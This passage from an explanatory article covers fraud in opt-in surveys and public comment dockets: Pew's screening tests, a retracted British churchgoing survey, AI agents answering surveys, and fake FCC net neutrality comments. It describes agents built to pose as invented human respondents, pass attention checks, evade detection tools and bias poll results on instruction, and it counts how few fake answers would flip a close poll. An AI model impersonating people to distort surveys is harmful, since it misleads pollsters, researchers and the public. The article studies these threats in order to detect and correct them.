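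The first reason applies in Britain too. Young people from ethnic minorities are hard to recruit, and the 2024 churchgoing survey set targets for combinations of age and ethnicity to represent them well. YouGov explains that fraudsters pose as members of such groups because they expect more surveys and rewards, and that there are few genuine members to outnumber them. The targets therefore left the sample more exposed to fraud.

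A modest overall rate of contamination can hide a severe one in a subgroup. For example, if 400 of a survey's 10,000 respondents are bogus, the overall rate is 4%. But if 1,000 respondents say they are aged 18 to 24, including half of the bogus ones, then 20% of that group is bogus, compared with 2.2% of everyone else. A user who asks a model what young people think will then get an answer based on the most contaminated part of the data.

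### Pew's test of three ways to remove them

Most of these problems would matter less if pollsters could reliably remove bogus respondents. Mercer tested three methods on the postelection survey of 11,114 Americans described in the first section. He chose them because older checks, which look for people who finish too quickly or always choose the same option, miss most bogus respondents.

*Trap questions* ask about things that almost nobody has done. In this survey, 6% said they used Fizzypress, an invented social media site, and 9% said they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920. Ten per cent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 8% claimed to have served on a rare class of icebreaker. Mercer treated anyone who said yes to any of the four as a bogus respondent, which removed 18% of the sample.

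*Prescreening* normally happens before the survey begins. A commercial system called Sentry asks a few short questions, looks for pasted or irrelevant text, and checks the person's device and location. Mercer let everyone through and recorded that 5,369 people (48%) would have failed. Of those, 70% had given a problematic written answer and 47% had tended to say yes to everything.

*Voter-file matching* means looking up each respondent in a national database of registered voters. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and the researchers found 73% of those people in the database. This removed 64% of the sample, leaving 3,977 people.

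No one knows which respondents were bogus, so Mercer measured three signs of careless answering before and after each method. The first was *yea-saying*, which he defined as answering yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. The second was problematic answers to an open question about what politicians should know about the respondent's situation, such as keyboard mashing, product praise like "Excellent quality", and the single word "Pizza". The third was the *order effect*, which is how many points an option gains when it is listed first instead of last.

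| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Yea-saying, all adults | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Yea-saying, ages 18–29 | 10% | 2% at most | 4% | 25% |
| Yea-saying, Hispanic adults | 13% | 2% at most | 3% | 18% |
| Problematic open answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | Almost unchanged |
| Average order effect | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |

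Trap questions and prescreening improved the data by similar amounts, but prescreening removed more than twice as many people. It may therefore have discarded many honest respondents, though the test results aren't enough to tell how many. After either method, the order effect remained and at least 5% of the open answers were still unusable. The researchers classed about 1% of the original answers as probably written by AI, but they could recognise only the obvious cases, and AI agents built to pass as human respondents are harder to catch.

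Voter-file matching made yea-saying worse because it excluded respondents who declined to give their name and address. Only 3% of them were yea-sayers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Careful people have good reasons not to give their home address to an unknown survey, while people who say yes to everything will agree to this request too. Looking respondents up in the file did not lower the rate, which was also 12% among those matched. Some bogus respondents had given a real voter's details, possibly someone else's.

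Matching may still be useful for other purposes, such as learning whether a respondent has voted before. But a pollster that "verified respondents against the voter file" does not necessarily have cleaner data than one that did not. A model should not treat that phrase in a methods statement as a sign of quality unless the pollster also reports how the people it excluded answered.

Even successful screening left a different error. Before screening, 84% of those who said they were registered to vote reported having voted, compared with a better estimate of about 77%. Trap questions and prescreening raised the figure to 87%. "Voted" was the last option, and bogus respondents tend to choose options near the top, so removing them revealed how many of the genuine respondents were keen voters. The same happened with vote choice, where all three methods turned a tie between Trump and Harris into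 a lead for Harris.

### Where opt-in surveys do well

People still use opt-in surveys despite these failures, partly because random-sample surveys are slow and expensive. FiftyPlusOne's control survey in Mississippi cost only $1.50 an interview and took four days. In *If it looks wrong it probably is wrong*, Averkiou reports that Curtice and Bobby Duffy of King's College London acknowledged at the conference that random-sample surveys face rising costs and falling response rates. If a government announces a policy on Monday, an opt-in poll may be the only measurement of opinion available by Friday.

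Opt-in surveys are also fairly safe when an opinion is common and the public is evenly divided on it. If the public splits 50–50 and 5% of respondents are bogus, the bogus answers will shift the result by at most 2.5 points, and only if they all favour the same side. Before any screening, Pew's opt-in survey had the two presidential candidates within 2 points of their actual shares, although two errors had partly cancelled out. Such surveys can still be wrong about a common behaviour, because the people who join panels may be unusual in that respect. Pew's survey missed turnout by 7 points.

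Pollsters can also improve. YouGov says that fewer than 1% of its British panellists now fail its fraud tests. If 1% of respondents were bogus and all claimed to be monthly churchgoers, a true 8% would appear as 8.9%, an error that most users could accept. But the failure rate is YouGov's own figure, and it can't include bogus respondents the tests miss.

A model should therefore give the kind of question as much weight as the kind of survey. An opt-in poll is reasonable evidence of whether adults approve of the prime minister, but poor evidence of how many people under 25 hold an extreme belief. For the second kind of question, the model should use a random-sample figure instead whenever one exists.

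Duffy gave the conference a rule of thumb: "If something surprises you that much, it's probably wrong". AAPOR's similar advice would have caught this error, though not Wedgewood's plausible inventions. Churchgoing changes slowly and decades of good data already existed, so a single survey was far too little evidence for a fourfold rise among the young in six years.

### What a search still finds

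For most of the year before the withdrawal, the claim received much more attention than the evidence against it. Curtice concluded in a December 2025 briefing that British Social Attitudes did not replicate the revival. According to Pew Research Center, the briefing received no media coverage in the following three weeks. The Guardian and Sky News were still citing the revival uncritically in January. Humanists UK says that at least one council based long-term plans on the expected growth of religion among young people.

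Nobody appears to have counted how many of the old articles now carry a correction, but some do. The Baptist Times' *The quiet revival* has a note near the top about the Bible Society withdrawing the report. Other copies are harder to correct. The Bible Society's slides, with the figures by age, are a separate file on the Churches Together in England website. A model that opened the file directly would miss any warning on the page that links to it.

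The original coverage also repeated a misleading margin of error. The Stream's *Dramatic Growth in Gen Z Christians as Quiet Revival Surges Across Britain* quoted the claim that both samples had a 1% margin of error at 99% confidence. That margin is about right for a random sample of 13,146, but YouGov's respondents had volunteered. A model that repeated it would have made the figure sound much more certain than it was.

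The Bible Society maintains that the broad story may still be true even though this survey can't support it. In Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?*, Williams cites record Bible sales and a 21% rise in 2024 in Catholic baptisms of people over seven. Both can increase while total attendance falls, since converts are few compared with regular churchgoers. The Society also cites a random-sample survey by Pew in which 50% of Christians aged 18 to 34 attended monthly, compared with 34% of older ones. In British Social Attitudes, the attendance gap between Christians under 35 and those aged 55 and over averages 6 points, compared with 7 before the pandemic. Both surveys' figures measure churchgoing among young Christians, a shrinking group, rather than among all young people. NatCen suggests that some congregations look younger mainly because older members have stopped coming.

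A repeat survey should help settle the matter. YouGov planned to finish the fieldwork by early summer 2026, using the 2024 method with all the fraud checks on. Williams expected a report "probably in October" and was also looking for a company to run a random-sample survey. Neither organisation appears to have published results by early December. The random-sample survey would be more informative, because even a YouGov sample without fraudulent responses could contain too many churchgoers.

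In September 2026 the Evangelical Alliance, which represents evangelical Christians in Britain, made a new claim that "the UK church is growing", based on a survey of 8,407 adults by the firm Whitestone Insight. Christian Today's *Most practising Christians are evangelical, study finds* reports that 3.8% of respondents were "classic evangelicals", of whom 43% were under 35 and 62% were men. That group contains only about 320 people, so a few dozen bogus respondents would make a large difference. The article does not say how Whitestone recruited its sample, and there is no evidence that any of the answers were false. Evangelical churches do attract many young people from ethnic minorities, so honest respondents could produce the same age pattern. But even if every answer was honest, a single survey can't show growth.

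## An experiment with AI agents that answer surveys

Mercer's trap questions worked because careless people say yes to almost anything. They are little use against an *AI agent*, a program built on a language model that carries out a whole task by itself, because an agent reads each question. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a test of such an agent in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2025. The paper later won one of the journal's annual prizes (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026). Other survey researchers have disputed how much the study proves.

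### What the agent did

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, gave the agent an invented person's age, gender, race, education, income, state and party. It had to answer as that person would, stay consistent with its earlier answers and pass as human. The agent took 20 standard attention checks as each of 300 invented people and failed only 10 of the 6,000 trials. It also never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon, so Mercer's questions about the space station would probably not have detected it.

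A short instruction was enough to bias the answers. When Westwood asked about the 2028 presidential election without one, 38% of the invented people chose the Republican. This rose to 97% when he told the agent to favour Republicans and fell to 1% when he told it to favour Democrats. The party they claimed to belong to hardly changed, so a pollster who checked the sample's balance of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed the bias.

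Agents run only for the survey payments would distort results too. Without instructions, 56% of the invented people chose the Democrat, a lead of 18 points. If such agents made up 5% of the sample in a tied race, the poll would show the Democrat ahead by 0.9 points. Westwood did not calibrate the answers against a large human sample. He used a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, for the main experiments, and another model might lean differently.

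### How many fake answers change a poll

Suppose a poll has n genuine respondents and someone adds k fake answers, all for the candidate who is behind. Then:

new lead = (old lead × n − k) / (n + k)

In a poll of 1,500, a one-point lead is 15 people. Fifteen fake answers erase it, and a sixteenth puts the other candidate ahead. Larger changes take far more:

| New result, if A really leads by 1 point | Fake answers for B | Share of the sample |
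|---|---|---|
| Tie | 15 | 1% |
| B leads by 5 points | 95 | 6% |
| B leads by 10 points | 184 | 11% |
| B leads by 20 points | 394 | 21% |

Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Adding between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead, though he did not add answers to any real poll.

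The number is small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,500 people, the margin of error on the lead between two candidates is about 5 points, twice the margin on either candidate's share. A one-point lead was therefore too small to show who was winning, and a model that described the race as "about even" would have given the same answer after the attack.

Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 fake answers would have put the other candidate ahead by more than the margin of error. Both ends of that range are higher than before by 45 answers, or about 3% of an average sample. He seems to have used the margin of error for one candidate's share. The margin for the lead is larger, so exceeding it would have taken more fake answers.

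Averaging polls offers only limited protection. In Westwood's simulation, an attacker reached only five of ten polls and added fewer than 30 answers to each sample of 1,500. Those answers would shift the lead in each of the five polls by up to 2 points without making any of them stand out as an outlier. The average lead would shift by about 1 point, which is enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

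Policy questions are usually less sensitive to fake answers. If 40% of 1,500 people favour a proposal, adding 15 fake supporters raises the figure to 40.6%, and it would take 300 to reach 50%. But few pollsters may have asked about the proposal, so there may be no second poll to compare with the first.

### How often it happens

An agent's ability to pass the checks doesn't show that anyone is using it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that operates unaided inside a survey company's panel. They argue that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey it has been given. To remain in a well-run panel, it would also need a believable account history and would have to avoid checks that compare behaviour across many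 surveys. The journal rejected their reply. Andrew Gordon, one of its five authors, works for Prolific, which supplies survey respondents to researchers, and David Rothschild used to advise the company.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, an April 2026 preprint also led by Gordon, tried to measure how common agents are among 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses in twelve of the samples. It flagged about 16% of the other 400, which came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The flagged Mechanical Turk responses probably came from older, simpler bots, because they were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the chatbots that Gordon's team ran through the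 same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, and it profits if researchers trust online samples. Westwood declined an invitation to take part, citing that interest and outsiders' inability to examine the tool. In a trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. But a tool that wrongly flags 2% of people could still make no mistakes among 124, so some of the "under 1%" may be honest respondents. The trial also used only five AI systems, so it is weak evidence of how well the tool would catch an agent designed to avoid it.

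In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, a university team (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) later published its tests in full and tried them on people it had watched take the survey in person. The team counted anyone who failed at least one of five tests as possible AI. On Prolific, 12 of 200 respondents failed, a rate not statistically distinguishable from that of the people tested in person. On Mechanical Turk, 41% failed. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers, and some agents may have passed.

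To see what the tests might miss, Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that would avoid detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. A seventh designer knew every test and could practise on the survey, and the tests never caught the final version of that designer's agent. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1.

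People who ask a chatbot for help are a separate problem, and the best evidence about them comes from their own chat records. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, to 712,930 surveys and other tasks they had completed. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one task, they used it on only 1% of all the tasks. The rate showed no detectable rise over more than three years, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of the cases. These figures leave out other chatbots, which most of the workers also used, and someone running many agents would be unlikely to volunteer their records.

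| Study | What it counted | Respondents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* | Surveys apparently completed by software | Twelve samples | Under 1% |
| | | Mechanical Turk | About 16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed any of five AI tests | Tested in person | 2.4% |
| | | Prolific | 6.0% |
| | | Five other platforms | 8.6% to 19.6% |
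| | | Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Tasks done with ChatGPT's help | Prolific | 1.0% |

Suspect answers can change a survey's findings. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Without the respondents who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

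A language model that reads a published poll can't repeat this correction, because the best of the five tests relied on how respondents typed, which the poll doesn't include. Agents are much harder to detect from their answers alone. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) tested detectors on surveys that agents had completed. Given one such survey and one completed by a person, existing detectors would on average pick out the agent's about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A new method that compares a respondent's answers with one another raised this to 75%.

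### Who gains from faking answers

Survey fraud was profitable before AI agents existed. Two American market research firms, Op4G and Slice, billed clients more than $10 million between 2014 and early 2025 for work that included fabricated answers, according to *Third Man Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire. The firms paid small fees to people they called "ants," who posed as ordinary respondents. In later years, false data brought in about 90% of the firms' revenue.

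The firms often mixed genuine answers with the false ones, so their clients could not tell how much of the data was bad. Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026) reports that David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, discarded the data for a study of mindfulness and collected it all again. The new data supported his main findings. A medical journal retracted another study because its authors had lost confidence in their conclusions, although they could not confirm that their data was false.

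Agents could make this kind of fraud cheaper. Westwood estimates that his agent costs about 5 cents per survey, so a survey that pays $1.50 would leave a profit of $1.45. The risk of losing the payment also seems low. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 cases in which researchers decided whether to pay a worker who had used ChatGPT against a study's explicit instructions, and the researchers paid in all 60.

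Random-sample panels are better protected because volunteers can't join them and, as Kennedy of Pew Research Center points out, cheats could earn little from them. Five fake accounts in opt-in panels, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives about $11 for each, so using AI to answer them would earn at most about $22 a month.

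The $30,000 figure assumes that no company limits how many surveys a person can take, but some opt-in companies do. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) describes such a limit on its own panel, which the company sells access to. Verasight also requires a phone number from a paid American carrier and checks people against public records. In Zhang's study, 8.6% of Verasight's respondents failed the AI tests, a lower rate than on most other platforms but still significantly higher than among the people tested in person.

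Low pay also doesn't deter someone who wants to change the result. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a review by a research organisation that runs its own random-sample panel, notes that some people fake answers for ideological reasons. Even at $6.23 a survey, the 15 answers that erase a one-point lead would cost only $93, plus whatever it took to open accounts and get them into the right poll. Requiring an invitation is a much stronger defence than low pay, because an attacker in a random-sample poll would need the cooperation of 15 people who had already been invited.

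Inviting people at random does not stop them from handing the survey to a chatbot, as Kennedy accepts. In late 2025, Gallup checked 2,220 members of its random-sample panel for careless answers. Raynes reports in *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels* that seven ways of combining the warning signs each flagged between 1.1% and 2.4% of those members. Gallup was checking its own product, and signs such as rushing or repeating the same answer would not expose a careful agent. But because Gallup selects the members itself, one person could not easily supply many of the answers.

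### What recruitment tells a model

The way a poll recruited its respondents indicates how easily fake answers could have got in, though not how many did. Surveys that anyone with the link can answer carry the greatest risk. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that was shared through social media and professional groups in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses, but received 32 in the first three weeks and 2,334 in the fourth, and suspected that AI had written most of them. A model should not treat percentages from such a survey as public opinion unless the researchers explain convincingly how they removed the fake answers.

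The supplier of an opt-in panel matters more than the fact that it is opt-in. Prolific and Mechanical Turk are both opt-in, but 6% of respondents failed the AI tests on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. If a poll doesn't name its supplier, a model can't estimate which rate is closer to the poll's own. A statement that respondents "passed attention checks" should no longer count as evidence that they were human, because Westwood's agent passed nearly all such checks.

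If 1% of the answers in a well-vetted panel were fake, they would move the lead in a close race by about 1 point even if they all favoured the same candidate. A model can still use such a poll to say that a policy has 60% support, but it should not name a leader when the gap is a point or two. The model can treat mass infiltration by agents as unlikely if the poll used a random sample and the pollster did not add respondents from an online marketplace.

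These inferences also depend on when the poll took place. Gordon told Retraction Watch in spring 2026 that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. A low rate measured then is weak evidence about a poll taken a year later, especially if agents like the one that cost $6.23 become cheap enough to run at a profit.

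## The fake comments on US net neutrality rules

A public consultation usually accepts comments from anyone, and one person can send thousands, whereas a survey company can at least limit who answers and how often. American federal agencies invite comments before they change a regulation and publish the comments online, where journalists, researchers and language models can read them.

The best-documented case of mass fakery in such a consultation concerns *net neutrality*, the principle that internet providers must treat all data the same. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had rules that barred providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. In 2017, under its new chairman, Ajit Pai, the FCC proposed to repeal these rules. It took comments from 27 April to 30 August and received more than 22 million, a record. It repealed the rules that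 December.

### Who sent them

The New York Attorney General, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General: broadband industry is behind fake FCC comments*, gives the breakdown:

| Source | Fake comments | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group | Over 8.5 million | For repeal |
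| A 19-year-old in California | Over 7.7 million | For keeping the rules |
| Unknown, with many addresses outside the United States | Over 1.6 million | For keeping the rules |

The fakes were therefore almost evenly divided, with about 52% for keeping the rules and 48% for repeal.

Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign. According to internal documents that the Attorney General obtained, the aim was to suggest "widespread grassroots support" for repeal and give Pai "volume and intellectual cover". This is *manufactured consensus*, in which a few actors create the false appearance that many independent people agree.

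The campaign relied on *lead generators*, firms that collect people's contact details and sell them. These firms were supposed to find people willing to have a comment sent in their name. One advertising firm claimed that more than 1.5 million people had agreed, but according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*, none had. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen in a data breach and dumped online. It took most of the rest from comments it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier. Other firms used names and addresses they already held.

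Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Attorney General said that the campaign's organisers had ignored red flags, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Because the names were real, checking that the commenters existed would not have exposed the fraud.

### How analysts sorted the comments

In 2017 outside analysts had to work from the comments themselves, without the Attorney General's documents. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, published the most detailed analysis that November, *More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (HackerNoon, 2017). He had been a summer clerk for an FCC commissioner who supported the rules, but he released his data and code so that others could check his work.

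He first counted exact copies using a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code. Identical texts always get the same code, so a computer can count copies without comparing every pair of comments. This reduced the 22 million comments to 2,955,182 different texts. Many of those were still nearly identical, because a changed signature or an extra space produces a new code.

To catch near-copies, Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017), in the Pew Research Center study *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*, scored the similarity of pairs of comments from 0 to 1, based on the characters they used, and treated 0.95 or more as a match. Two versions of a letter with the sentences in a different order scored 0.98. Leaving out a short opening sentence gave a score of 0.95, just enough to count as a match. By this strict standard, only 6% of the comments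 were unique, and the seven most common texts made up 38% of the total. Six of those seven opposed the rules, but the most common one, with 2.8 million copies, supported them.

Kao also grouped comments by meaning. He represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and averaged the lists across each comment. He then used software to group comments with similar averages, which produced nearly 150 clusters. The 20 largest campaigns accounted for more than 17 million comments. Fewer than 800,000 comments belonged to no cluster and had no duplicate.

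In one large cluster of comments for repeal, almost every comment was worded differently, but all of them made the same points in the same tone. Kao compared them and found that they came from a template with interchangeable phrases. In a sentence about who should choose internet services, some comments had "individual citizens" where others had "people like me", and some had "products" instead of "services" (Fortune, 2017). A template with only 20 such places and two choices for each can produce 1,048,576 different comments. Kao found 1.3 million comments from the template in this cluster, and a program looking for identical text would have missed nearly all of them.

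On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived within a single second. The largest burst, of 475,482 comments on 19 July, was almost entirely in favour of the rules. In a burst of 86,237 on 24 May, no two comments were identical, but all followed the same patterns. Exact matching would have treated these comments as separate, but their timing linked them. Hitlin and colleagues caution that bulk filing is not improper in itself. An advocacy group may collect signatures for weeks and submit them all at once.

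Other researchers asked people whether they had written the comments in their names. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 of them, and 72% said they had not written the comments, according to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People* (2017). A project called Truth in Public Comments wrote to a random sample of 450,000. Among those who replied, 88% of the people named on comments supporting repeal denied sending them, compared with 4% of those named on comments supporting the rules.

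The 4% understates the fakes on that side, where the Attorney General later found over 9 million. The survey probably missed them because they used invented people, who cannot reply to an email. Hitlin and colleagues found more than 8 million comments with throwaway email addresses, designed to disappear within hours. Asking people whether they wrote a comment is a good way to find stolen identities, but it misses nearly all invented ones.

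### Why duplicates are not the same as fakes

Many identical comments come from real people who sign a form letter, and they hold the opinion as much as someone who writes a page. Fight for the Future, which was campaigning to keep the rules, accused Pew of confusing this kind of advocacy with fraud in *The FCC sabotaged its own public comments process* (2017). Pew corrected two factual errors but rejected the wider criticism, according to Next TV's *FFTF, Pew Spar Over FCC Net Neutrality Docket Analysis*.

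The Attorney General's figures support the group's general point. If nearly 18 million of 22 million comments were fake, about 4.2 million were genuine. Kao found fewer than 800,000 unique comments, so at least 3.4 million genuine comments must have been copies or close variants. An analyst who kept only the unique comments would have discarded about four fifths of the real participants.

Kao avoided that mistake by calling only the 1.3 million template comments fake and saying that there were probably several million more. Even if the Attorney General's total of fake comments includes all 1.3 million, they make up only 7% of it. Text analysis could show that a campaign existed, but not whether the people named in it had agreed. Handan-Nader's *fcc-comments*, a later data set of the whole docket, comes with a warning that there is still no reliable way to tell whether mass comments were sent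 with the named person's approval. The data set is on Hugging Face, where developers share models and training data, so a model could learn from these comments without the warning.

### Which signals still work

The people who faked comments in 2017 reused text because writing millions of different comments would have cost too much, and a language model removes that cost. In 2021, Farrell and Schneier pointed out in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the scheme because it was fairly crude, and that AI could produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine.

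| Signal | What it showed in 2017 | Use against comments that AI writes individually |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or nearly identical text | 94% of comments had a match | Very little |
| Phrase-swapping template | 1.3 million comments | Very little |
| Similar meaning | Nearly 150 clusters | Some, but real people also share arguments |
| Submission time | Nine bursts of over 75,000 in one second | Only if the sender is careless |
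| Email address | 57% of comments had a repeated or throwaway address | Good if the agency makes people confirm it |
| Asking the named people | 88% of those who replied about pro-repeal comments denied them | Good for stolen names, poor for invented ones |
| Company records | The industry campaign | Good, but requires legal powers |

The FCC's website was supposed to verify email addresses, but only 3% of the comments definitely went through the check. The last three signals in the table depend on information outside the text. A chatbot reading a docket has at most the comments, the names and the dates, and it can't write to the commenters or demand a contractor's files.

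Those limits make it hard to find a proven case of AI-written comments. The best-known possible case is in Southern California, where the air quality regulator considered phasing out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments opposing the plan came through CiviClick, which calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times story reprinted by Government Technology. The regulator's board rejected the rule 7 to 5 in June 2025, Planning Magazine reports. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes the comments as AI-generated, and 22 state and local officials have asked for an investigation.

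Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. The Sierra Club campaigns for such rules and CiviClick has a business to protect, so neither is neutral. Better evidence of fraud comes from a separate campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, run by another firm that advertises AI. Ten people named as senders of comments said they had never sent them, so someone misused their names, whether or not AI wrote the text.

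Some campaigns still use templates. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favour of a proposed federal rule on 401(k) retirement accounts and found that they apparently came from five templates. Some comments were in the names of dead people. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) adds that reporters tried to reach dozens of the supposed senders and found five cases in which the person or a relative said the comment was not theirs. Searching for matching text is therefore still worthwhile, because shared templates are good evidence of an organised campaign, but their absence no longer suggests that the writers are independent.

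### A count anyone could inflate

Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on regulations.gov, the site that many federal agencies use, without writing any comments. Someone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad tested this on one proposal, and the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026).

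The press reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants, but the true number was just over 164,000. The government removed the question from the form on 4 September and relabelled the count six days later. News stories with the old figure remain online, so it is safer for a model to use the number of published comments.

Even an accurate count of comments doesn't measure public support. Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot* that the law governing rule-making does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. An agency looks for arguments and facts it may have missed, and the thousandth copy of a letter adds none. For that reason *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the alarm about fake comments "over-wrought", while accepting that agencies should try to weed them out. This is a reasonable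 defence of the process, and also a reason for a model not to treat comments as votes.

### The range of possible answers

Suppose an analyst knows what fraction of the comments are fake, but not which ones or which side they took. The mixture equation from the first section then gives a range for the true share instead of a single figure:

lowest possible true share = (m − e) / (1 − e)

highest possible true share = m / (1 − e)

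Here m is the measured share in favour and e is the contamination share. The lowest value assumes that every fake was in favour, and the highest assumes that every fake was against. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The economists Horowitz and Manski derived these limits in a 1992 working paper, *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, which became the 1995 article *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*. They proved that the range can't be narrowed without further information.

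If 70% of comments favour a proposal and 10% are fake, the lowest possible share among the genuine ones is 0.6 / 0.9, or 67%, and the highest is 0.7 / 0.9, or 78%. The range widens quickly as the contamination share rises:

| Contamination share | Possible true share when 70% of comments are in favour |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70% to 71% |
| 5% | 68% to 74% |
| 10% | 67% to 78% |
| 20% | 63% to 88% |
| 40% | 50% to 100% |
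| 70% or more | 0% to 100% |

The table also shows that a majority must be real if the contamination share is smaller than the lead. With 70% in favour and 30% against, the lead is 40 points, so most genuine comments must be in favour if fewer than 40% of all comments are fake. The analyst needs only an upper limit on the contamination share, because the range for 10%, for example, includes every result that a smaller share could produce.

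Knowing something about the fakes' views also narrows the possible range. If at least half of the fakes in the 10% example are in favour, the highest possible true share falls from 78% to 72%.

These limits assume that the fakes were added to the genuine comments. The Public Sentiment Institute instead altered genuine answers, switching some respondents to another candidate. When answers are altered, the people whose answers changed may differ from the rest, and Horowitz and Manski show that the range is then m − e to m + e, or 60% to 80% in the same example.

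The method does not narrow the estimate for the net neutrality docket. Kao counted about 8.6 million comments for repeal, which leaves roughly 61% for the rules if we ignore the few off-topic comments. About 81% of the comments were contaminated. The formulas give a lower bound of −105% and an upper bound of 321%, so the true share supporting the rules could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The Attorney General's breakdown solves this problem because it shows which side the fakes took. Subtracting the 8.5 million fakes for repeal from Kao's 8.6 million leaves about 100,000 genuine comments for repeal out of 4.2 million, so about 98% of the genuine comments would have supported the rules. This estimate is sensitive to small errors because it is the difference between two large, rounded numbers. If Kao's count was too low by half a million, the result would be 86%. Either way, most genuine comments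 would have supported the rules, as his reading of the unique comments also suggested.

### What the real commenters could not show

Kao read a random sample of 1,000 of the unique comments and found only three that clearly favoured repeal. This gives an estimate of 99.7% against repeal, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.1% to 99.9%. The data support his conclusion that nearly everyone "passionate enough about the issue" to write their own comment wanted to keep the rules, but not his conclusion that the docket showed "overwhelming actual public support" for them.

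A poll from the same summer shows the difference. For Consumer Reports' *Net Neutrality Survey* (2017), interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers and reached 1,005 adults. They described the rules briefly and asked whether people supported them:

| | Consumer Reports poll, July 2017 | Kao's sample of unique comments |
|---|---|---|
| For the rules | 57% | 99.7% |
| Against | 16% | 0.3% |
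| Neither | 21% | – |
| Don't know or refused | 6% | – |

More than a quarter of the public took no side, and people without an opinion seldom write to a regulator. Among those who did take a side, 78% supported the rules, which is less than 4 supporters for every opponent. In the comments, the ratio was about 330 to 1. If the poll is right, a supporter was roughly 90 times as likely as an opponent to write an individual comment. Because of sampling error in Kao's data, that multiple could be as low as 30 or as high as 280. His method also left out opponents who signed form letters.

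One reason for the imbalance may be the television comedian John Oliver, who urged his viewers in May to send comments supporting the rules. More than 2.1 million comments arrived in the five days from 8 May, though many may have been fake. On 12 July, when websites held a day of action for net neutrality, 1.4 million arrived. These efforts reached people who already supported the rules or were easy to persuade, and no effort against the rules appears to have mobilised as many real people.

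The contaminated docket was slightly closer to the poll than the unique comments were. It showed 61% support for the rules, 17 points below the poll's 78% among people who took a side, while the unique comments showed 99.7%, 22 points above it. As in Mercer's election survey, the fakes had hidden an imbalance among the real participants. A model that learned to recognise every fake comment would still have overstated support for the rules, and the narrow range around 99.7% would have made it more confident. Correcting for who comments requires information about the people who didn't, which a docket does not contain.
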